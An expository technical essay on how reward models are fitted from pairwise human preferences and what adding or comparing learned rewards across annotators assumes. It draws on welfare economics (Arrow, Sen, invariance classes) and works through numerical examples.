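# Measurement scales of learned reward functions and what combining them across people assumes

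## From pairwise choices to reward numbers and social welfare rankings

A reward model is a function that gives each answer to a prompt a number. AI developers fit the function to human judgments about which answers are better, then train a language model to produce answers that receive high numbers. The people who supply the judgments (annotators) often disagree. A developer can fit a single function to everyone's judgments, or fit one function per person or group and combine the results, for instance by adding them up or by choosing the answer whose worst-off person or group has the highest reward. Both ways of combining the results treat the numbers as readings on a shared scale. Adding one person's 3 to another person's 5 makes sense only if their units match, and calling the first person worse off makes sense only if a given number stands for the same level of satisfaction in both.

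Since the 1970s, welfare economists have had a precise vocabulary for this difficulty. It classifies utility numbers by which comparisons between people they support. The vocabulary also applies to reward models because the standard way of fitting them comes from the statistical theory of utility.

### How preference training works

Nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF from early work on control problems to language models. In 2019 researchers had people choose among four completions of a text. Later projects used pairs, first for summaries and then for question answering and general chat. The optimisation methods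 came from control engineering, where a designer writes the reward function and its numbers have a definite meaning, such as energy used. A reward model's numbers have only the meaning that the fitting procedure gives them.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. It starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. For a prompt x, an annotator sees two answers, y and y′, and marks the better one. When annotators rank several answers at once, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

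The Bradley–Terry model connects these choices to rewards. Write r(x,y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Each additional point multiplies its odds of winning by about 2.7.

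The formula can also describe an annotator who judges each answer by its true reward plus a random error, drawn afresh each time, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on the right), the chance of picking y is exactly σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)). Other error distributions give other formulas. Normally distributed errors, for example, replace σ with the cumulative normal curve. On this reading, the unit of reward is the assumed scale of the annotator's errors, and an annotator who picks y over y′ 73% of the time values y one unit more than y′.

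Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Each recorded choice adds a cost of

log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)))),

where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. If the model puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the cost is 0.31. If it puts that answer one point behind, the cost is 1.31. When 73 out of 100 comparisons favour y, the total cost is lowest with y about one point ahead. The result is the same whether one annotator wavered across the 100 comparisons or 73 annotators firmly preferred y and 27 firmly preferred y′. In practice r is a neural network, so it also produces rewards for prompts and answers that no annotator has ever seen.

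In the last step the developer trains the language model against the reward model. The trained model, written π, should earn a high average reward without moving too far from the model before preference training, which goes by the name of the reference policy, π_ref. The training objective is

average of r(x,y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities that π gives to different answers have moved away from those of π_ref. The weight λ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write this weight as β or 1/β, a letter that elsewhere stands for how reliably an annotator's choices follow that person's utilities. The two quantities have nothing to do with each other.) With unlimited flexibility, the best policy has a simple form:

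π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ).

If the reference policy produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the trained model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, the odds in favor of that answer rise to about 22,000 to 1. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor when the developer fits the reward can therefore become large after training. The final model depends on the sizes of reward differences as well as their order.

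### The vote inside a pooled reward model

Most developers fit one reward model to everyone's choices without regard to who made them. When annotators hold different views, this amounts to holding a vote, and Halpern and colleagues show which voting rule it follows. They consider an ideal case with a single prompt, unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any number. At the best fit, the predicted rate at which an answer beats a randomly drawn rival equals the actual rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, answers with higher actual win rates must have higher rewards. The rewards therefore rank answers by their win rate against a random rival, which is the Borda rule.

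The rule favours answers that are broadly acceptable. Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But B has an average win rate of 72.5%, because every annotator prefers it to C and 45% prefer it to A, while A's average is 55%. If all pairs are compared equally often, the pooled model gives B the highest reward. If the developer then deletes C from the data, A gets a higher reward than B, because 55% of annotators prefer it, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

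### Arrow's theorem and the missing information

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that trouble of this sort is general. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out four conditions that Arrow placed on any method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- Unrestricted domain: the method yields a complete and consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
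- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no method satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting fails on unrestricted domain, because for some sets of preferences one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. The Borda rule fails on independence, as the deletion of answer C showed. Arrow's theorem prompted a long search for methods that satisfy weaker versions of the conditions. Bossert and Weymark (2004), in *Utility in Social Choice*, call the results "rather negative as well".

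In the 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen traced the problem to the input. A ranking records that Ana prefers x to y, but not how strongly she prefers it or whether she is better off than Ben. Arrow had left this information out on principle. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* links to neoclassical economics. Sen replaced the list of rankings with a list of utility functions (u_1, …, u_n), one for each person, which economists call a profile. A rule takes a profile and returns a social ranking, so Sen could ask how the possible rules change as the numbers in the profile carry more or less information.

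### Invariance classes

Some of the numerical detail in a profile isn't meaningful. If Ana's utilities for two answers are 2 and 4, an analyst could write them as 20 and 40 and still describe the same preferences. An invariance class is the set of changes to people's utility numbers that leave the meaningful information unchanged. A rule respects the class if its social ranking stays the same after every change in the set. The larger the set, the less information the numbers carry and the fewer rules respect the class.

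d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, compare a profile to a collection of contour maps, one for each person. With the least information, each map shows only which direction is uphill, and nothing connects one map to another. Comparable levels connect the contours, so that a reader can say whether a point on Ana's map is higher than a point on Ben's. Measuring how steep the slopes are takes information of another kind.

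The table lists five classes that cover most cases. In it, φ is any strictly increasing function, each a is any positive number, and each b is any real number. A subscript i means that the function or number may differ from person to person. Summing ranks options by total utility, and maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person.

| Invariance class | Changes that carry no information | What remains comparable between people | Summing permitted? | Maximin permitted? |
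|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | φ_i(u_i) | Nothing | No | No |
| Cardinal non-comparability | a_i·u_i + b_i | Nothing | No | No |
| Cardinal unit comparability | a·u_i + b_i | Gains and losses | Yes | No |
| Ordinal level comparability | φ(u_i) | Levels | No | Yes |
| Cardinal full comparability | a·u_i + b | Gains, losses and levels | Yes | Yes |

"Ordinal" means only the order of the numbers matters. "Cardinal" means the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's numbers also matter, as with temperature, where a rise of ten degrees is twice a rise of five in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

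A small example shows why the last two columns have the entries they do. Ana and Ben have utilities for a short answer and a long answer to the same prompt. The first row gives their original utilities, and each later row applies one of the changes from the table above.

| Change | Short answer (Ana, Ben) | Long answer (Ana, Ben) | Winner by sum | Winner by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 9 | 4, 6 | Short (11 to 10) | Long (4 to 2) |
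| Add 10 to Ana's numbers | 12, 9 | 14, 6 | Short (21 to 20) | Short (9 to 6) |
| Take the square root of every number | 1.41, 3 | 2, 2.45 | Long (4.45 to 4.41) | Long (2 to 1.41) |
| Multiply Ana's numbers by 10 | 20, 9 | 40, 6 | Long (46 to 29) | Short (9 to 6) |
| Multiply every number by 3 and add 5 | 11, 32 | 17, 23 | Short (43 to 40) | Long (17 to 11) |

Adding 10 to Ana's numbers raises the total for both answers equally, so the sum still favours the short answer. In general, a change of the form a·u_i + b_i multiplies every total by a and adds the same constant to each, which cannot alter their order. It can change who is worst off, however, and here Ben replaces Ana as the worst-off person, which reverses the maximin choice. Taking the square root of everyone's numbers leaves the maximin choice unchanged, because applying the same increasing function to everyone never changes who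 is worst off or which minimum is higher. But the square root compresses large numbers more than small ones, which reverses the sum's choice. Multiplying Ana's numbers alone reverses both choices. Under cardinal non-comparability that multiplication should make no difference, so neither rule can be used there.

### How far each class narrows the choice of rule

The table shows which classes each of the two rules is compatible with. Economists have also proved results in the other direction, starting from a class and deriving the rules that remain. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, assume independence, a strong version of the Pareto condition, and anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap places. Under these assumptions, if gains are comparable and levels are not, summing is the only rule left. Roberts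 notes that without anonymity, weighted sums, which count some people's utilities more than others', also qualify.

If levels are comparable and gains are not, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and so on upwards. They need two more assumptions, one that people who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking, and one that excludes the mirror-image rule favouring the best-off. Summing also satisfies both, so in their framework the two rules differ only in the information they use. Someone who accepts the other conditions must therefore add utilities if only gains are comparable, and use leximin if only levels are. If both are comparable, the conditions allow either rule.

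Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds under cardinal non-comparability. This surprises many people, since the numbers now carry information about how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Roberts explains that the size of a gap in one person's utility is meaningful only relative to another gap in the same person's utility, that comparing two gaps takes at least three options, and that independence forbids using a third option to rank two. It follows, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) state in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, that no social ranking of utility lists can be anonymous, respect unanimous preferences and stay unchanged when each person's numbers are rescaled separately.

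Another option is to give up independence, as the pooled reward model does. The Borda rule needs only each person's ranking, and it uses the presence of other options to measure strength of preference. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that a voting procedure can produce comparisons between people as a by-product in this way, but they doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging social welfare, as opposed to settling a vote.

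A shared zero adds no comparability between people if it can be moved and the rule for ranking outcomes must handle every possible profile of utilities. d'Aspremont and Gevers considered changes of the form a + b_i·u_i, in which everyone has the same origin but a separate unit. They proved that a rule that gives the same ranking after all such changes must also give the same ranking after all changes of the form a_i + b_i·u_i, in which the origins are separate too. This is cardinal non-comparability. The result depends on being free to move the common origin. If zero has a fixed meaning, only changes of the form b_i·u_i remain, and if Ana is above zero and Ben is below it, that stays true under all of them.

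Full comparability permits both rules, but not every rule one might want. Blackorby and Bossert report that, in a society of three or more people, anonymity, strong Pareto, minimal equity and indifference to unconcerned people leave only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total utility whenever the totals differ. Roberts finds the restriction troubling. Suppose a rule ranks utilities of 10 and 10 for two people equal to 8 and 14. Stretching or shrinking everyone's numbers around 10 is permitted, so the rule must also rank 10 and 10 equal to 9 and 12, and to 6 and 18. Such a rule's inequality aversion cannot increase as inequality grows.

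In *Ethics Without Numbers*, the philosopher Nebel does without invariance conditions. If every utility in a profile doubles, the analyst may have changed the unit, or everyone may have become better off, and an invariance condition treats the two cases alike. Nebel's framework replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they represent, which distinguishes real changes from changes of notation. This matters for the objection about inequality, because a real widening of the gap between two people need not count as a change of scale.

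In Sen's framework, the comparisons come not from these theorems but from an ethical observer who looks at everyone's situation and writes down a profile. d'Aspremont and Gevers call this a preparatory stage and concede that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about the value judgments that go into it. A developer who combines rewards learned from different people takes on the observer's role. The annotators' choices do not fix the zero of these rewards, and the unit depends on an assumption about noise.

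## What comparison data fix about a person's reward and what they leave open

Let u_i(x,y) be the utility that person i gets from answer y to prompt x, measured on the scale that a developer would want to use for adding or comparing people's utilities. Suppose the person's choices follow these utilities with consistency β_i, so that the chance of choosing y over y′ is

σ(β_i · [u_i(x,y) − u_i(x,y′)]).

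At β_i = 0 the person tosses a coin, and as β_i grows the person almost always picks the answer with the higher utility. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to this person's choices leaves β_i out of the formula and looks for a reward r_i that gives the same probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, that requires

r_i(x,y) − r_i(x,y′) = β_i · [u_i(x,y) − u_i(x,y′)]

for every pair of answers to the same prompt. Rearranging, r_i − β_i·u_i has the same value for y as for y′, so it depends only on the prompt. Call it b_i(x). The fitted reward is therefore

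r_i(x,y) = β_i · u_i(x,y) + b_i(x).

A developer who wants u_i has to remove b_i(x) and divide by β_i. The person's choices reveal neither.

### Why the zero is free

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to r_i leaves them unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such a function. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same trained model. The second result holds because, in the formula for the best policy, the added function multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one.

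A developer with a single reward function can therefore put the zero anywhere. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects set the average reward to zero for every prompt, to reduce variance. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) compares several such rules and recommends making the scores sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimates. That is a good statistical reason, but it is unrelated to how well off anyone is. If Ana is delighted by every answer and Ben finds all of them useless, setting each person's average to zero hides that difference.

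The number of free constants in a person's reward depends on which answers are compared. When annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning how strong preferences are, makes the related point that rewards can be meaningfully compared only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems only with poems, a neural network will still output rewards for a poem and a piece of code, but the choices give no reason to trust the difference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, study comparisons between answers to different prompts. Enough of these would connect one person's prompts and leave a single free constant for that person. More choices from that person cannot remove it, because it is added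 to both sides of every comparison.

In some tasks a shift matters even for a single reward function. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point for every step it takes towards a goal. Adding two points per step does not change any choice between equally long stretches of behaviour. But the agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

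### Why the unit comes from the noise

A person's consistency, β, and utility affect the choice probabilities only through their product. If Ana picks y over y′ 73% of the time, her fitted rewards differ by one point, but her utilities could differ by 1 with β = 1, by 2 with β = 0.5, or by 0.1 with β = 10. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, multiplying the rewards by a number c and dividing every β by c leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1, which amounts to measuring a person's utility in units of that person's own noise.

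Shejole and colleagues estimate how reliable individual crowdworkers are, but they assume that all workers share one reward function. Under that assumption, a worker whose fitted gaps are twice another's on every pair must be twice as consistent. The data still don't determine the overall scale, so Shejole and colleagues fix it by centring the rewards and giving them a root-mean-square size of 1, and they adjust the workers' β values to match. The sign also needs an assumption, because setting c = −1 reverses the rewards and turns honest workers into workers who tend to choose the answer they value less, while the predicted choices stay the same.

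Without a shared reward function, the same pattern could also mean that the first worker cares twice as much. Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have long tried to separate differences in consistency from differences in taste. In *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, Hess and Rose accept that people differ in consistency but call these attempts "misguided". Developers who combine separate rewards do so because people disagree, so they cannot assume a shared reward.

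Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from annotators who never waver. Each annotator adds a personal bias to an answer's common utility and always picks the answer with the higher total, so the randomness comes from which annotator judges the pair. On this reading, the unit of a group's reward is the spread of opinion within the group. If 95% of one group and 60% of another prefer y, the fitted reward gaps are 2.9 and 0.4, however strongly the members of each group feel. Treating the two groups' units as equal assumes that a given level of agreement within a group means the same strength of preference in both.

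Without noise of either kind, a person's choices reveal only how they rank outcomes, because nothing sets a unit. Knox and colleagues give an example in which this ranking doesn't determine the better action. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. A person who compares the three outcomes will always put the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is worth more than 10.

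### Models that learn the noise

Some reward models estimate the noise along with the reward. In a Gaussian reward model, the value of an answer varies around a mean r(x,y) with standard deviation s(x,y), and the chance that y beats y′ is

Φ( [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] / √(s(x,y)² + s(x,y′)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Developers use the standard deviation to represent disagreement about an answer, which the Bradley–Terry model can express only by shrinking the gap between rewards.

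Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that, with this flexibility, comparisons no longer fix the scale of r and s. Adding a constant to r leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying r and s by the same positive number. For example, mean rewards of 3 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give the better answer a 92% chance of winning, and so do means of 30 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the noise in advance, so only the constant is free. Fang and colleagues recover both r and s by adding labels that place each answer above or below two quality thresholds.

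Both answers in a comparison usually belong to the same prompt, so the same algebra lets a flexible model use a different constant and multiplier for every prompt. If a developer fits one Gaussian model per person, the unit may therefore change from prompt to prompt as well as from person to person.

### When the shape of the noise is unknown

So far we have treated the shape of the noise as known, and therefore also the curve that turns a gap in reward into a choice probability. The next table converts two choice rates into reward gaps under three curves. With the linear curve, each extra unit of reward adds the same number of percentage points to the choice probability until it reaches 100%.

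| Assumed curve | Gap at a 73% choice rate | Gap at a 95% choice rate | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 2.94 | 3.0 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.61 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| Linear | 0.23 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

Only the ratios in the last column can be compared across rows, since each curve has its own unit. These ratios can determine which response has the higher total reward. Suppose Ana picks y 95% of the time, while Ben and a third person, Carla, each pick y′ 73% of the time. Under the logistic and normal curves, Ana's gap exceeds the other two combined, so y has the higher total. Under the linear curve, Ben's and Carla's combined gap is slightly larger than Ana's, 0.46 to 0.45, so y′ has the higher total.

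Other shapes change the inferred gap more. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, Crowd-BT, in which each worker reports the opposite of their judgment with a fixed probability. If that probability is 20%, a 73% choice rate corresponds to a logistic gap of about 2 instead of 1, and no gap can produce a rate above 80%.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers the case where the curve is completely unknown but the same for all comparisons. An analyst could then apply some increasing function to all the gaps, change the curve to compensate, and predict the same choices. But the transformed gaps must still be consistent, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the data contain at least three answers per prompt and sufficiently varied gaps, the only transformation that preserves these sums is multiplication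 by a constant. Kallus proves that the rewards are then determined up to one overall scale and a shift for each prompt, so the ratios between gaps can be recovered.

That result assumes unlimited data. Suppose Ana picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that she will pick A over C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. Even if the first two rates were known exactly, she would have to repeat the last comparison about 4,000 times before the difference reached two standard errors. No annotator does that, so in practice developers assume the curve's shape instead of estimating it.

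Kallus's result also depends on the curve being the same for every pair. Without some such assumption, even the order of a person's utilities is in doubt. Someone who picks y 60% of the time may prefer y′ but habitually click the side of the screen where y appeared. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) state in *Time will tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. In the working-paper version, they add that nobody can test the noise independently of the preferences using choices alone. They propose using response times as further evidence.

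### Which invariance class learned rewards belong to

We can use the decomposition r_i = β_i·u_i + b_i(x) to place learned rewards in the classes of welfare economics. For a single prompt, b_i(x) is one number for each person.

If everyone has the same β, each person's reward equals a·u_i + b_i, where u_i is their utility, the multiplier a is the same for everyone, and the shift b_i is separate for each person. This is called cardinal unit comparability, and it means that gains and losses can be compared between people but levels cannot. If β may differ from person to person, the reward equals a_i·u_i + b_i, which is cardinal non-comparability. The same classification applies to groups, with β_i replaced by a measure of how closely a group's members agree.

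| Assumption about the choices | What remains free | Invariance class | Summing permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic noise, same β for everyone | a·u_i + b_i | Cardinal unit comparability | Yes |
| Unknown curve, same curve and β for everyone, varied gaps | a·u_i + b_i | Cardinal unit comparability | Yes |
| Logistic noise, β may differ | a_i·u_i + b_i | Cardinal non-comparability | No |
| Separate Gaussian model for each person | a_i·u_i + b_i | Cardinal non-comparability | No |
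| No noise | φ_i(u_i) | Ordinal non-comparability | No |

The second row follows from Kallus's theorem if we treat the person as part of the prompt. The theorem then leaves open a single scale shared by everyone and a separate shift for each combination of person and prompt. Maximin is not justified in any of the rows, because the personal shifts alone can change which option it selects.

Giving everyone the same β assumes that if two people choose between a pair of answers equally reliably, they have the same amount at stake. The developer supplies this comparison between people. It is easy to overlook because β does not appear in the Bradley–Terry formula.

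The personal shifts do not change how summed rewards rank the answers to a prompt, because they add the same constant to every answer's total, as in the example of Ana and Ben. They also do not change how average summed reward ranks policies, as long as the policy does not affect which prompts arrive, since every policy's average then changes by the same amount.

Rescaling individual rewards can change which of two answers the sum favours whenever people disagree about them. Let P be the total of the reward gaps of those who prefer y, and N the total for those who prefer y′, both positive. The sum favours y if P is larger than N. If we multiply the rewards of everyone who prefers y by a positive number t, the difference between the totals becomes tP − N, which is positive if t exceeds N/P and negative if t is smaller. A ranking therefore holds under all individual rescalings only if nobody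 opposes it.

A developer who knows only the range of β can sometimes still tell which answer has the higher total utility. If everyone's β lies between 0.5 and 2, the true gaps of the people who prefer y add up to at least P/2, and the true gaps of the others add up to at most 2N. Answer y therefore has the higher total utility if P is more than four times N. With a narrower range, a smaller margin is enough.

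The common multiplier a does not change the ranking, but it affects training. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Kallus removes this dependence by setting a limit on the trained model's average divergence from the reference policy instead of fixing λ.

All this assumes that the developer knows who made each choice. Some methods instead infer hidden groups from the choices, which adds another ambiguity. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports a proof by Zhao and Xia that different mixtures of Bradley–Terry groups can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. With two groups and at least five items, all compared with one another, this happens only for a set of parameter values of measure zero. Even when the choice probabilities determine the mixture, the zero of each group's reward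 scale remains arbitrary, and its unit still depends on the noise assumed for that group.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does, such as recorded driving. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a source of data is sufficient for a purpose. The test groups together all reward functions that would produce the same data. The data are sufficient if all the reward functions in a group lead to the same result for that purpose. This is close to Sen's approach, with a training objective in place of a social ranking.

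Behaviour usually narrows down a person's reward function less than comparisons do. Perfectly rational behaviour fits every reward function that makes the same actions optimal. Fewer reward functions fit if the person chooses actions with Boltzmann (logistic) noise of a known level. Even then, an analyst can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it when the person leaves, or move reward between an action's chance outcomes while keeping the average the same, without changing the predicted behaviour.

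Comparisons between complete courses of behaviour, with Boltzmann noise and known β, fix the total reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of any length fix the reward of every possible step exactly. They point out that this result depends on very flexible comparisons, including some between a single step and an empty fragment. The empty fragment removes the free constant because its total reward is zero by definition, but comparisons between two answers to a prompt include no such option.

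They also stress that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the error rate depends on the size of the gap in reward, a property that "will not hold for many other kinds of decision noise". Their theorems take β as given. If β is unknown, each person's reward has an additional free multiplier.

Skalse and colleagues find that most of these ambiguities are harmless for computing one agent's best policy in the environment where the data came from. But when individual β are unknown, the data are not enough to rank answers by summed rewards, because rewards that fit the data equally well can give opposite rankings.

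Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the form of a person's irrationality is known. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The model with consistency β is a planner with one adjustable number. If the planner can be any such rule, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because for any pattern there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces it.

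Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not exclude such planners. Three of the simplest explanations of any behaviour are that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, that they greedily pursue a reward for doing exactly what they do, and that they perversely minimise the opposite reward. A realistic account of human biases is more complicated than any of these, and reversing both its planner and its reward gives an account of similar complexity. They conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply.

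No developer would adopt these degenerate explanations, so the result is a poor guide to how wrong a learned reward is likely to be. It does help show that equal β is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call the free scale of a reward function "unproblematic" because rescaling does not change one agent's preference ordering. That is correct for one agent, but when rewards are summed over several people, rescaling one person's reward can change which option has the highest total, so the choice of scale becomes a normative assumption too.

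### Centring, penalties and shared networks

Fitted rewards always come out as definite numbers. Where the choices leave something open, some part of the modelling procedure has settled it.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make this step explicit. All annotators in their model share one reward function, and an annotator's consistency depends on characteristics such as age or expertise through a formula with several terms. The coefficient of one term is fixed. Otherwise, doubling the rewards and halving the consistencies would fit the data equally well. Suppose the fixed term is 1 and the only other term is proportional to years of experience. The unit of reward is then the noise of an annotator with no experience. Counting experience from a five-year baseline instead would change the unit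 without changing any predicted choices.

Liu and colleagues also put an upper limit on the size of every parameter. Such a limit rules out extreme values but does not fix the scale within the range it allows.

Sharing a network across annotators does not fix a common scale for their rewards either. Developers often let all annotators share the main part of a network and give each person a separate final layer. Multiplying one person's final layer by ten produces another model that the architecture allows. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure, in which agents put different weights on shared reward components. Shared components make people's rewards easier to describe side by side, but doubling all of one agent's weights doubles that agent's contribution to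 a sum without changing the agent's ranking of outcomes. If the network permits only small personal adjustments, people's scales will come out similar because of that restriction.

Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, can strongly affect the fitted gap between two rewards. Suppose Ana compares y with y′ ten times and picks y every time. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ResponseRank* cites the classical condition for avoiding this: a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. Ana's choices fail it because y′ never wins. Now add a penalty of k/2 times the square of the gap. With k = 1 the fitted gap is 1.6, and with k = 0.1 it is 3.4. If Ben also always picks y but makes 100 comparisons, his gap at k = 1 is 3.4, about twice Ana's, only because he supplied more labels.

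When an annotator does not always make the same choice, more data reduce the influence of the penalty. If Ana picked y 73% of the time, her fitted gap would settle near 1 as her choices accumulated, whatever the value of k. But that limit is β_i times the difference in her utilities, and more comparisons cannot separate β_i from that difference.

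## How annotator consistency becomes voting weight

When a developer ranks answers by the total of separately fitted rewards, the personal shifts b_i(x) do not affect the order. What remains is

Σ β_i·u_i(x,y),

a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is their consistency. A person whose β is three times another's counts three times as much.

Suppose three people compare two answers, X and Y. The first person favours X by one unit of utility and has consistency β = 3. The other two each favour Y by one unit and have β = 1. Y has the higher total utility and majority support, but the fitted reward differences (X minus Y) are +3, −1 and −1, so the summed rewards favour X by one point.

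A pooled reward model ranks the answers the other way. The first person picks X 95.3% of the time, and the others pick it 26.9% of the time. If all three label the same number of comparisons, the share of labels for X is

(0.953 + 0.269 + 0.269) / 3 = 0.497.

Y therefore wins narrowly, as it would in a majority vote.

### Influence in a sum and in a pool

Pooling the data limits each person to one full vote per comparison, whereas summing rewards sets no limit. In pooled data, people who waver contribute less because their labels partly cancel. The other two people each pick Y 73.1% of the time and X 26.9% of the time, so each adds a net 0.46 of a vote for Y. Together they add 0.92, slightly more than the net 0.91 that the first person adds for X.

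The next table changes only the first person's consistency.

| First person's β | Summed reward gap (X minus Y) | Pooled share choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 42.3% |
| 3 | +1 | 49.7% |
| 4 | +2 | 50.7% |
| 10 | +8 | 51.3% |
| 100 | +98 | 51.3% |

At β = 4 the first person wins under both methods, so pooling limits the effect of consistency without removing it. If the other two people had β = 2, the pooled share for X could never exceed about 41%, but the first person would still decide the sum with any β above 4. The limit matters little when all the fitted gaps are small. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so the pooled share is close to one half plus a quarter of the average fitted gap, and the two methods usually agree.

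*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that each person gets the same average utility from a model trained on pooled choices as from a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and answers as that person would. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. The trained model chooses between two answers with the logistic probabilities that the pooled reward implies. At the best fit, the answers it chooses have the same average features as the answers the annotators chose, so they also give each person the same average utility.

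The equivalence holds on average over questions, and it depends on the model choosing at random in this way. When the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, choosing this way corresponds to a penalty weight of λ = 1. With a smaller λ, the model picks the pooled winner more often than the annotators did.

Capping influence can lower total utility when some people have much more at stake than others. If a small group cares intensely about an issue and a large majority leans slightly the other way, the lottery mostly serves the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a version in which the annotator drawn always gets their favourite answer, and prove that its total utility can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable total. They found no such extreme cases in four datasets covering kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers. However,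 they estimated each participant's preferences by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to that participant's own choices, so the preference strengths in this test were already in units of each person's noise.

### How pooled labels depart from average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive an approximation for the difference between pooling and averaging. Let m be the average reward gap across people and V its variance. The pooled share is then roughly

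σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. It is negative when m is positive, so disagreement reduces the share of labels for the answer with the higher average reward. In the three-person example, m is 1/3. If everyone had that gap, 58.3% of labels would favour X. The variance term lowers the figure to 51.1%, and the terms that the approximation omits take it down to the true 49.7%.

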